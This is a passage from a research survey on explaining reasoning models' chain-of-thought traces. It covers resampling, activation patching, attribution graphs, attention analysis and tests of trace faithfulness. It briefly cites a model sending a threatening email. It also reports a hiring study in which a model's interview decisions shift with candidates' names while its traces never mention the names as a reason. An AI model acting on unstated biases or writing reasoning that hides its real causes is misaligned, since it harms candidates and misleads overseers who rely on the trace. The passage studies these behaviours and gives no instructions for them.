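By the usual standard, the model mostly did not use its written subtotal, but the edit left the first 511 in place, so the text contradicted itself. When the researchers changed both copies to 611, the model followed them every time, even though 111 + 400 is 511. This result, which appears only in an appendix, is probably the study's clearest evidence that the model relies on the subtotal when the text is consistent.

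Two more experiments examined how the network responds to an altered number. In the first, the researchers left the text unchanged and patched in activations, one layer at a time, from a run in which 611 was the correct subtotal. The model mostly followed the new number when they patched a layer between about 5 and 19, but not an earlier or later one. Kang and colleagues think that the early layers detect the mismatch, so patching after them avoids detection, and that patching very late has no effect because the model has already computed its result.

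The second experiment controlled where the model attended by imposing attention weights recorded from 20 other addition problems on runs with an altered number. The table shows how often the model followed the altered number.

| Attention weights | Followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| From other altered runs | 14.7% |
| From unaltered runs | 73.3% |

Imposing any outside weights could disrupt the network, so the important comparison is between the last two rows. It suggests that the network normally reads the subtotal but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong. If so, the edit reduced the dependence it was meant to measure.

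The main results concern one step in one small model, and only a few other steps behaved similarly. At the step where the model copies the total into its conclusion, forcing it to use attention weights from unaltered runs made it follow the altered number less often, not more. In simple text-edit tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B followed altered numbers much more often than gpt-oss-20b. Forcing attention is also an intervention and may not reproduce normal behaviour. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others in which changing activations switched on a pathway the network did not usually use, so an intervention can exaggerate a cause as well as hide one.

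### A limit of principle or of technique?

Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard in general to confirm by experiment how models behave when nobody intervenes. Their title compares the problem to quantum physics, where measuring a system can change its state. The comparison goes too far, because researchers can record every activation in an unedited run without affecting it, and can repeat the run as often as they like. They disturb the run only when they change it to learn what would have happened otherwise.

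Much of that disturbance seems to come from how the edit is made. For the same subtotal, the model followed the new number 21.1% of the time when researchers changed one copy, 73.3% with attention weights from normal runs, and 100% when they changed both copies. Better-designed edits can evidently remove much of the conflict that triggers a repair. Researchers can also check the continuation for a repair instead of recording only the final answer.

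But better technique can't settle every case. A competent model will write 511 after "111 + 400 =" in practically every run, so resampling almost never produces a different number, and any different number would be a mistake. To ask what would have happened if the subtotal had been 611, researchers have to decide what else should change. They could change one copy of the number, change both copies, or change the original problem so that 611 is correct. The model may respond differently to each of these edits. Woodward's rule, to change the cause and nothing else, doesn't determine which edit to make, because how much the network relies on one number depends on whether the others are consistent with it.

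This is a difficulty in principle, but it mainly affects steps that a model is bound to take. At sentence 13 of the trace on 66666, the model could easily have done something other than convert to decimal, and in other runs it did. In such cases we can get the alternatives from ordinary runs, and the main obstacle is the compute needed to sample enough of them.

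## Should an explanation cover one trace or all the traces the model might produce?

Resampling a step means studying runs other than the one that happened. Macar and colleagues argue that this is necessary because one trace is an inadequate basis for interpreting a reasoning model. They think researchers should study the distribution of traces the model could write for a prompt. A random draw determines which of those traces appears, so an explanation of only one trace is partly an explanation of that draw.

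Always taking the most likely token doesn't help because, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects, it discards all the other paths, however high their combined probability. Suppose the model starts on 66666 by counting binary digits in 40% of runs, by converting to decimal with one method in 30%, and by converting with another method in the remaining 30%. Counting digits is the most likely opening, yet 60% of runs convert to decimal.

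### An average that fits no run

When a model does something like send a threatening email, people usually want to know why it did so on that occasion, and an account of the average run may not help them. If half of all runs on 66666 count digits and the other half convert to decimal, averaging the runs gives a mixture of two methods that may not match any single run.

In *SliceGraph*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) measured how much runs with the same answer differ. They had each of three small models attempt 318 mathematics and science problems, 64 times per problem. They cut the runs into slices of 256 tokens, recorded the most active MLP neurons in each slice, and linked slices that shared many of these neurons. They grouped runs that passed through similar parts of the resulting graph into families. In 85.5% of the 954 problem-model pairs, the correct runs fell into more than one family.

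The families are narrower than strategies, so that is weaker support for treating runs one at a time than it sounds. Two people compared pairs of runs without knowing which family each run came from. They judged runs from the same family to use the same strategy in 94.4% of clear cases, but they saw different strategies in only 47.6% of pairs from different families. A general description of the strategy might therefore fit several families well.

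Researchers can also describe each family of runs separately and report how common it is, rather than averaging over the whole distribution. This would tell us which kinds of run the model produces, but not how the steps of a given run depended on one another.

### Explaining one trace with AttriCoT

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, a method for single traces. The method first divides the text into units. In their experiments, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues split the prompt into sentences or lines, and the trace and final answer at blank lines. They merged neighbouring units if there were more than 100.

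They then build a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes. The variable for a unit is the average log probability of its tokens, given everything before it. The equation for unit t is:

log probability of unit t = γₜ + Σ αₛ,ₜ × I(prompt unit s) + Σ βᵣ,ₜ × I(earlier output unit r) + error

I is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, and γₜ is a constant. If a unit has a score of 0.69 for a later unit, removing the earlier unit roughly halves the probability of a typical token in the later one.

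To estimate the scores, Wei and colleagues delete one unit at a time and run the model on the remaining text. One forward pass gives the probability of every token in that text, so they can measure the deletion's effect on all the later units without generating anything. With 5 units in the prompt and 100 in the output, the method needs 106 passes, including one on the original text. By comparison, resampling a trace of average length sentence by sentence takes about 14,400 continuations.

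The last step fits the equations by linear regression. The default version deletes each unit exactly once, so the regression adds nothing, and a unit's score is the fall in log probability when that unit is missing. Another version also deletes random pairs of units, which gives the regression something to average over. This version takes more computation, and its results were only slightly better.

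Wei and colleagues tested the scores with perturbation curves. For each output unit, they ranked the earlier units by score, deleted the top-ranked ones together, and measured how far the log probability fell. They repeated this with increasing numbers of units, up to 20%, and calculated the area under the curve. A larger area means the method ranked the units with the largest joint effect near the top.

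The experiments used four reasoning models and five datasets, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. AttriCoT beat the next-best method, sentence masking from *Thought Anchors*, in 19 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. On easy mathematics problems, its area was 3–19% larger than that of the better version of sentence masking. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much less well.

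The test is close to what AttriCoT measures, since both delete units and record the fall in log probability. The rival method was designed to measure something else, the change in the whole distribution over next tokens. Still, the results show that the effects of single deletions help to predict the effects of joint ones.

They don't show that the scores identify everything a step relied on. The figure 419,430 appears in nine printed sentences of the trace on 66666. Deleting one might have little effect because the other eight remain, so all nine could get low scores even if deleting them together would make the later text far less likely. Adding pairs of deletions wouldn't fully solve this, because a linear equation can't represent a unit that matters only when another is missing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations and single deletions are limitations.

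Like other off-policy edits, a deletion also creates a text that the model might never have written. If the original continuation then has a low probability, we still don't know what the model would have written instead. AttriCoT can help explain why sentence 23 followed from what came before it, but it can't show whether the model would have reached 19 without that sentence.

### Mapping a thousand traces

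Global chain-of-thought analysis takes the opposite approach. Its developers generate 1,000 traces for one prompt and look for steps that recur. They first split the traces into chunks, which are usually sentences but can be smaller when a sentence contains several ideas. They then cluster the chunks in two stages:

- A sentence-embedding model compares the chunks. The program merges clusters only if every pair of chunks in the result has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
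- A language model judges the borderline cases, and a second algorithm merges clusters when most of those judgements favour it.

Each cluster becomes a node in a graph, and each trace becomes a path through the graph. On six test prompts, the average trace had 316 tokens and became a path of 33 nodes. The traces took up about 35 times as much space as the graphs.

The researchers adopted strict merging rules after an earlier method failed. At first, they merged any two chunks that were similar enough, but one chunk resembled a second, which resembled a third, and so on, until a single cluster contained unrelated steps.

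To test whether the graph preserved anything useful, they used it to predict how often the model would reach the right answer from a given prefix. They took about 100 prefixes for each prompt and estimated the true rate from 150 continuations of each. They predicted the rate by averaging the outcomes of the 20 traces whose paths best matched the prefix, weighting closer matches more. They developed the method on one competition problem and tested it on six puzzles.

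The graph had the lowest average error across the six puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well when given 20 of the traces. A constant guess of 50% beat the other four methods, which were Gemini without any traces and three methods that compared texts directly without clustering them. The graph's lead over those four is therefore much less impressive, and the researchers say that no method did very well. The prefixes also came from the same 1,000 traces used to build the graph, so the matches for a prefix could include the trace it came from.

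Using whole sentences instead of chunks made the predictions slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. This somewhat supports the common practice of treating sentences as units. But text may be a poor guide to larger stretches of reasoning. When Chen and colleagues replaced neuron activity with text embeddings of their 256-token slices, they got a usable graph in only 21 of 954 cases. They had designed the rest of their procedure around neuron activity, so a different procedure might get more from the text.

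The work on global chain-of-thought analysis also included a coarser method. A strong language model read about 100 traces and listed the main strategies with some keywords for each, and a program then used the keywords to label all 1,000 traces. For the problem about 66666, this method found the two familiar strategies, converting to decimal and counting digits, but many runs switched between them repeatedly, often to check an answer. Because a single run can use both strategies, the distribution doesn't divide neatly into runs that convert and runs that count.

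### A bias that no trace mentions

Macar and colleagues used many traces to study how a candidate's name affects a model's hiring decisions, which reading a single trace would almost never reveal. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, using the same résumé with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. Models' decisions can vary with such names, but their traces virtually never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason.

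The researchers chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, with an average interview rate of 46.3%. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, 16,000 in all, and then continued each trace once from every sentence. One continuation reveals very little about a sentence's effect, so they grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters and averaged over each cluster to get a usable estimate of how much that kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview. Before clustering, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words so that these would not affect the clusters.

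For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. Macar and colleagues also report that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encouraged rejection, but their detailed results are less clear. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 points for one résumé, but "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the most favourable sentences for four others.

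They then compared traces about Black women with traces about White men. Sentences that made an interview more likely tended to be more common in the traces about Black women, with a correlation of 0.25 (p = 0.004). This matches the direction of the bias in earlier research, but the correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation between clusters. The number of clusters is also uncertain. The mediation analysis used 16 per résumé instead of 32, and the reported p-value fits 16.

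That analysis estimated how much of the names' effect on decisions passed through the sentences that appeared. The average was 77.5%, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This figure may be too high, because the analysis used only which sentences appeared, not the resampled continuations. Macar and colleagues point out that "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the decision. If some clusters contain sentences like that, the analysis would attribute the earlier text's effect to them.

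Even so, the name seems to work much as the professor's hint did, by making some ordinary remarks more common and others less.

### Why this run?

The résumé study doesn't show whether a particular candidate was rejected because of their name. Suppose the model rejects a candidate in 60 of 100 runs under one name and in 54 of 100 under another. If every run that ended in rejection under the second name would also have done so under the first, the name made the difference in 6 of the 60 rejections, or 10%. But if all 46 runs that led to interviews under the second name would have ended in rejection under the first, the name made the difference in 46 of the 60, or 77%. Both possibilities fit the same rates, so sampling more traces can't show which is true.

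To choose between them, we have to specify what it means to repeat a run with the same randomness but a different name. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) use a standard sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a distribution that leaves each token with its usual probability. Researchers can then change the text, keep the random numbers and see which token is chosen. The second paper also gives a way to infer suitable random numbers from text the model has already written.

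Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and draws A. If a change to the text raises A's probability to 0.7, reusing the random numbers from the original draw will always produce A again. If the change lowers it to 0.3, an ordinary resample would produce A 30% of the time, but reusing the random numbers produces it 50% of the time, because half of the random numbers that produced A before would still produce it.

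*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) stresses that the method always favours the observed token in this way. This seems reasonable for one word in a fixed place, but in a long trace the two texts soon stop lining up, and a random number that favoured "Wait" at one point in the original argument will favour it at an unrelated point in the new one. Other sampling methods would give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the answer depends on the sampling program as well as the network.

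*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) offers a less ambitious way to account for chance in a single run. It follows one trace but estimates the distribution of answers at selected prefixes along it, then classifies the run by when the right answer was the most likely. In a "rescue", the right answer was not the most likely at the start but was by the end. In a "stochastic miss", the right answer was the most likely at the end, but the model happened to give another. In a "fragile success", the model gave the right answer even though it was not the most likely one at the end.

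The trace on 66666, in which the proposal to convert reversed a fall in the chance of 19, was a rescue if 19 was not the leading answer at the start. If 19 led at first and then lost its lead for a while, the trace was what Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call a "detour success". Either way, an explanation of this run should include the proposal to convert. A fragile success would need a different explanation, because no step had made the right answer the most likely and success depended heavily on the final draw.

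A single-trace method such as AttriCoT is suited to studying how the steps in a run depended on one another. Researchers need multiple traces to find out what the model tends to do and how changing the prompt affects that. Explaining why a particular run ended as it did usually requires both its trace and some idea of what else could have followed from each point in it. Any method for determining whether that run would have ended differently if something had been changed must also make an assumption about the randomness in sampling.

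### From one prompt to another

A distribution over traces still covers only one prompt. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments concern specific prompts, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

Across their eight résumés, some sentences had more consistent effects than others. Sentences saying that the decision was only whether to interview the candidate were among the most favourable for all eight, raising the chance of an interview by 1.2 to 7.5 points. But "The job is for a mid-level IT role" lowered the chance by 1.0 point for one résumé and 1.6 for another, and raised it by 1.1 for a third. These effects are small and are reported without error margins, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Still, it would be risky to assume that a sentence has the same effect wherever it appears, even with the same job and model.

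The graphs from global chain-of-thought analysis are even more specific to the problem, since a node for converting to decimal has no counterpart in a puzzle about slicing a bagel. They also depend on the model. On one algebra problem, gpt-oss-20b often used a strategy that Claude Sonnet 3.7 never used.

More abstract descriptions are easier to compare across prompts. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) draws a graph for each trace, with the answers the model proposes during the trace as nodes, then groups the graphs into general patterns. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' measures also apply to any question with a definite set of answers. They tested sixteen models on four benchmarks and measured, among other things, how many answers were effectively still in contention during a trace. About two-thirds of the variance in that number was between traces from the same model on the same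 benchmark. Some of this variance reflects differences between questions and some reflects chance, so a model's average on a benchmark is a poor guide to how it will reason in one run on a new question.

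## Can explanations of single forward passes be joined into one of the whole run?

Researchers can resample, cluster or delete text without examining the network. These methods can show that the proposal to convert 66666 to decimal changed the answer, but not how the network came to write the proposal or how later passes used it. Tools for explaining a single pass have improved a good deal since 2025, so a natural plan is to explain each pass in a trace and then connect the explanations.

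### What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a network took to produce one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since worked together to replicate and extend this work.

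Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It approximates the MLPs' outputs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training penalises both inaccurate outputs and heavy use of features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

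A replacement model, which uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs, doesn't always behave like the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Haiku, the largest transcoder reproduced the MLPs' outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%.

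To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each output back in as an error node. They also hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. If two features contribute 1.2 and 0.5 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total is 1.5, and the feature activates if this exceeds its threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace a cause back past one. When a user sent Haiku a request for malware with the words garbled, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

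Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes and edges that contribute little, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

A graph of a single pass can still be informative. On sums such as 36 + 59, Haiku's graphs show several rough methods working in parallel. Some features promote answers in about the right range, while others encode the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. A graph of the pass that writes 19 after "18+1" in the trace on 66666 might look similar.

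But a graph describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features in the original model. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

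### The missing account of attention

The graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the network attended to one earlier token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku continued with "Sally", and the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. The researchers found many prompts for which this omission made the graph essentially useless.

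Fixed attention is likely to be a serious problem for explaining long traces, which constantly repeat and compare earlier results. When the model restates 419,430 in sentence 33 of the trace on 66666, a graph with fixed attention could link the number to sentence 32, but could not explain why the model attended to that sentence instead of one of the subtotals just above.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head's attention score for an earlier position depends on the activations both there and at the current position. If aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current position and bⱼ is that of feature j at the earlier one, then:

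attention score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

The weight wᵢⱼ is fixed for that pair of features in that head, and the sum covers every pair. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles on the earlier "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

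The formula scores each position separately, but the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of the others, so a full explanation also has to cover why the other positions received less. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. They also had to give up the linear treatment of MLPs, so some edges may hold only for the prompt under study. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents another method, ACC++, which uses a single forward pass to identify the signals that cause attention and needs no replacement model.

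### What it would take to connect the graphs

Earlier passes affect later ones through cached activations and the tokens they produce. A graph for a late token covers the cached activations, because it includes features at every earlier position. But it doesn't explain why the model produced the earlier tokens. To explain the tokens that mattered, researchers would need a graph for each of them, then graphs for the tokens those depended on, and so on back to the prompt.

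With 235 active features per token, a graph for the last token of an average 4,208-token trace would start with about 989,000 features. Pruning would remove most of them. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, for a made-up acronym, had only 55 nodes after pruning. Even if every token in the trace had a graph that small, the graphs would contain about 231,000 nodes in total. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a single pruned graph takes considerable time and effort to understand.

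Replacement error need not build up from one pass to the next, because researchers can start each graph from the activations the original model produced. But a chain of graphs can still be less reliable than a single graph. If each graph correctly identifies the main cause of its token 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, a chain of ten graphs would be entirely correct only 35% of the time. Letting the replacement model write its own trace would be worse. Even if it agreed with the original on 99% of tokens, the two texts would diverge after about 100 tokens on average, although some of the differences would be harmless.

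A random draw also separates each graph from the next. No gradient passes through the draw, but the chance of eventually reaching a given answer does vary smoothly with the probabilities of the possible tokens:

V = Σ p(w) × V(w)

Before the model samples its next token, its chance of reaching a given answer is V. The probability of token w is p(w), and the chance of reaching the answer once the model has written w is V(w). Suppose the answer is 19, and the model has written "Let me try converting the" and will continue with "number" 60% of the time and "first" 40% of the time. If it reaches 19 in 90% of runs after "number" and 30% after "first", then V is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. A feature that moved ten percentage points of probability from "first" to "number" would raise V by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06.

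In principle, researchers could combine a feature's effect on the next token, taken from a graph, with each token's effect on the answer, estimated by resampling. This would again require the compute for resampling, although they could skip the many tokens the model was almost certain to write. The formula also leaves out any effect the feature has through cached activations.

Multi-token attribution avoids the draw by holding the text fixed and explaining several tokens together. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

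log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token, given everything before it)

Each term has a gradient with respect to the activations it depends on, so one backward pass can cover the whole sentence. Wei and colleagues' AttriCoT measures much the same quantity by deleting text. Neither method can show what the model would have written instead.

### Following attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention between tokens to find out which sentences received attention from later ones. This took less work than explaining each pass in full, which they did not do for any pass.

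For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Receiver heads are the heads that concentrate this attention on a few sentences. Heads that did so on one half of the problems tended to do so on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. They attended most to sentences containing plans, expressions of uncertainty or checks of earlier work, and little to calculations.

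Attention alone doesn't establish influence, so Bogdan and colleagues compared it with each sentence's effect on later ones, measured by resampling. The rank correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces but weak, averaging 0.22. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks.

They also switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads on problems that it normally solved 64.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 27.7% without the strongest receiver heads and to 37.3% without other heads, matched by layer. With 256 heads switched off, accuracy was 48.8% and 52.7%, respectively. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the model also relies heavily on the rest.

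Attention suppression tests links between particular sentences. Bogdan and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, kept the text the same, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed in each later sentence. In the trace on 66666, several links stood out:

- Sentence 12, which questions the answer 20, affected sentence 43, which states that the conversion gives 19.
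- Sentence 43 affected sentence 65, which asks why the two answers differ.
- Sentence 12 also affected sentence 66, which suggests that leading zeros don't count.

Sentence 12 mentioned a possible leading zero, so its link to sentence 66 may mean that the model reused the idea over fifty sentences later rather than deriving it again. Bogdan and colleagues call the whole pattern a tentative circuit, made up of a proposal, a conflict and a resolution.

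Across the 20 traces, the strengths of these links correlated with the corresponding resampling effects at 0.20 on average, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and also includes effects that pass through intermediate sentences. That is a reasonable explanation for a low correlation, but it leaves little basis for trusting any one link. Suppression also puts the network in an unusual state, since it continues a text it can only partly access.

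### Judging a step by its graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether wrong reasoning steps can be detected from their attribution graphs. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes out its steps but is not a reasoning model. They built a graph for each step and reduced it to statistics such as the number of active features, how strongly those features influenced the output, and how densely they were connected. A classifier learned to recognise wrong steps from these statistics alone.

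The table gives the chance, as a percentage, that each method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50. The other methods used only the model's output probabilities or raw activations.

| Task | Best other method | Graphs, trained on the same task | Graphs, trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 58.8 | 75.9 | 45.8–61.6 |
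| Arithmetic expressions | 76.5 | 92.5 | 55.1–69.6 |
| School maths problems | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4–57.0 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but a classifier trained on one task did poorly on another. Even with a score of 92.5, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The graph's shape contributed less than the paper's emphasis on structure might suggest. Removing the statistics on connections lowered the arithmetic score only to 90.9, while removing those on individual features lowered it to 88.3.

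In one case, Zhao and colleagues used a graph to repair a solution. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, which gave 105. The graph for that step included an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

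These repairs connect something inside one step to the outcome of the whole solution, as a joined explanation would have to. However, Zhao and colleagues made that connection by rerunning the model, not by linking one step's graph to the next. They also avoided reasoning models, because search and backtracking can obscure the computation behind a single step. And they consider their method to require too much compute to be a practical checker, even on the short solutions they studied.

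### Moving activations from the trace to the answer

Another way to connect a trace with its answer is to copy activations from one to the other. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple word problems, each with two prompts. One prompt included a worked example, so the model wrote out its own steps before answering. The other led it to answer immediately.

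For every token in the written steps, Dura and colleagues took the output of one attention head and copied it into the immediate-answer run, at the point where the model was about to give its answer. They measured how far this moved the model's preference for the right answer:

recovery = (M with patching − M without steps) / (M with steps − M without steps)

M is the score of the right answer token minus the score of the highest-scoring alternative. Recovery is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it has the same effect as writing out the steps.

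Copying from one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so Dura and colleagues grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and copied from all these heads together. This moved the model's immediate answers substantially closer to the ones it gave after writing steps. Activations from a different problem helped less, and random activations did not help.

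Switching off the chosen heads altogether reduced the number of problems the model solved with written steps from 21 of 32 to none. Switching off the same number of random heads left 12 right, but switching off heads selected for their response to random activations left only 4. Some of the chosen heads may therefore be needed for almost anything the model does. Many failures also involved more than reasoning, such as omitting the phrase that introduces the answer or mixing in details from the example.

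Although the method is called sequential, it inserts every patch at the start of the answer. It can therefore show that activations from many points in the trace help determine the answer, but not how one written step led to the next. It is also slow. Patching from one token took about 30 seconds on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters. At that rate, a 4,208-token trace would take about 35 hours.

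In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) did a similar experiment with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features much as transcoders do. They took features from runs with written reasoning on school maths problems and put them into runs without it. This made the right answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. The useful information was spread across many features, not only the top few.

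In the larger model, written reasoning also reduced the number of features active at once. That may not be a general sign of reasoning, because *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning reduced neuron activity on open-domain tasks but increased it on closed-domain ones. Pythia-70M is about 200 times smaller than the model that wrote the trace on 66666, and Pythia-2.8B is five times smaller. Neither Pythia model learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how far the Pythia results apply to reasoning models.

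### Could a shared workspace provide the link?

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported verbalizable representations that act like a shared workspace. The model can put these representations into words, and many of its processes can use them. If a reasoning model has such representations, they would be a good place to look for the connection between written steps, because there would be far fewer of them than features in a full set of graphs.

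In the trace on 66666, for example, the workspace might hold the conflict between 19 and 20 before the model writes "There's a discrepancy here." Later passes could then read the conflict from the cache, which might lead the model to recheck the conversion. An explanation could trace the conflict from sentence to sentence and use the graphs only to show how the network detected it.

The limit on serial depth applies to a workspace too, so a long chain of reasoning would still have to go through written tokens (or latent steps, in models designed to use them). Researchers would also need to show that the workspace's contents connect the steps. They could remove the conflict from the activations, leave the words in place, and see whether the model still goes back to check. If it does, the written words were probably enough to prompt the check.

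### Are the passes the whole story?

Some researchers think that explaining every forward pass in a run explains the whole run. A run consists only of forward passes and random draws, so an account of all of them leaves out no cause of the text. Zhao and colleagues lean this way when they argue that the computations behind single steps underpin more complex reasoning. Others think that a run is also organised into plans, checks and returns to earlier ideas, and that no list of passes shows this organisation. Bogdan and colleagues consider explanations of single passes too fine-grained for reasoning models.

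The view that explaining each pass is enough is most convincing when the run is a simple loop. Pan and colleagues describe the iteration head, a type of attention head found by Cabannes and others, which looks back at the latest written result to produce the next. To write "Step 5", for example, it attends to "Step 4". If every pass repeats one operation on a new input, someone who understands the operation and the starting point can predict the rest of the run.

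The trace on 66666 has no such rule. It moves from a quick answer to a conversion, then a check, then back to the quick answer. The table shows how different accounts might explain the change from 20 to 19.

| Account | What it would say about the correction | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A graph for each pass | Which features favoured "Alternatively" at sentence 13 and "19" at sentence 41 | Why those two passes belong to one correction |
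| Attention between sentences | Later sentences drew on the doubt in sentence 12 and the result in sentence 43 | What information they took, and whether the answer depended on it |
| Plans, checks and returns | The model tried another method, found a conflict, rechecked its work and then looked for the cause | Whether the network did what the words describe |

Some researchers describe how a trace is organised from its text alone. *LCoT-GV* (2026) represents each written step as a node and uses a language-inference model to find the logical relations between steps. It also describes an earlier method, LCoT2Tree, which arranges the steps in a tree, placing a step that moves the solution forward below the previous one and attaching a step that backtracks higher up. In the trace on 66666, sentence 64 would presumably attach near the top, because it returns to the idea of four binary digits for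 every base-16 digit. The tree makes this return easy to see, but it shares the weakness of any description based only on the text.

A graph of one pass could expose this weakness. In sentence 51, for example, the model appears to check its earlier multiplication by writing 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 again. If the graph showed that the second 24,576 came mostly from copying the first, the model would not have checked the multiplication. Only an explanation of a single pass could reveal this fact about how the run is organised.

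But researchers would look for the copying only because they had already recognised the passage as a check. One more copied number would not stand out in a set of graphs for thousands of tokens. The graphs also could not show what the check was for. To learn whether the model would have given up 19 if the second total had come out differently, researchers would have to change that total and let the model continue. A list of passes is a complete record of what happened, but calling the passage a "check" also describes what the model would have done with another result. The two kinds of explanation therefore depend on each other, and using graphs at a few important points in a trace seems more promising than trying to join thousands of them.

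## How can an explanation of a long computation be confirmed or refuted?

Suppose two researchers explain the run on 66666 differently. One thinks the model answered 19 because it converted the number to decimal. The other thinks its activations already favoured 19 before the conversion, which only confirmed it. They can't check either explanation against a known correct one, as they can with the model's answer.

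*SIFT* (2026) describes two ways to approximate the missing ground truth about whether a trace is faithful. Researchers can construct cases where they know the answer, for example by planting a decisive cue that the model doesn't mention, or they can ask experts to judge the trace.

Experts labelled over 1,000 traces from four models for *FaithCoT-Bench* and judged more than 300 of them unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic tests with these labels. When the model's answer was right, the tests scored 0.63–0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and a language model acting as judge scored 0.830. When the answer was wrong, no automatic test did detectably better than chance, and the judge fell to 0.679. A standard test that removes steps from the trace tended to rate the traces that experts considered unfaithful as more faithful.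 The same reversal appeared on traces with planted hints, which were labelled using an intervention, so the experts' judgements don't fully explain it. The judge's higher score is harder to interpret, because the judge and the experts both read the text and may share mistaken ideas about what faithful reasoning looks like.

Researchers therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone already knowing the explanation. The table lists five kinds.

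| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour nobody has examined | The explanation captures a pattern that extends beyond the original cases | The explanation is wrong or vague, or the behaviour is mostly chance |
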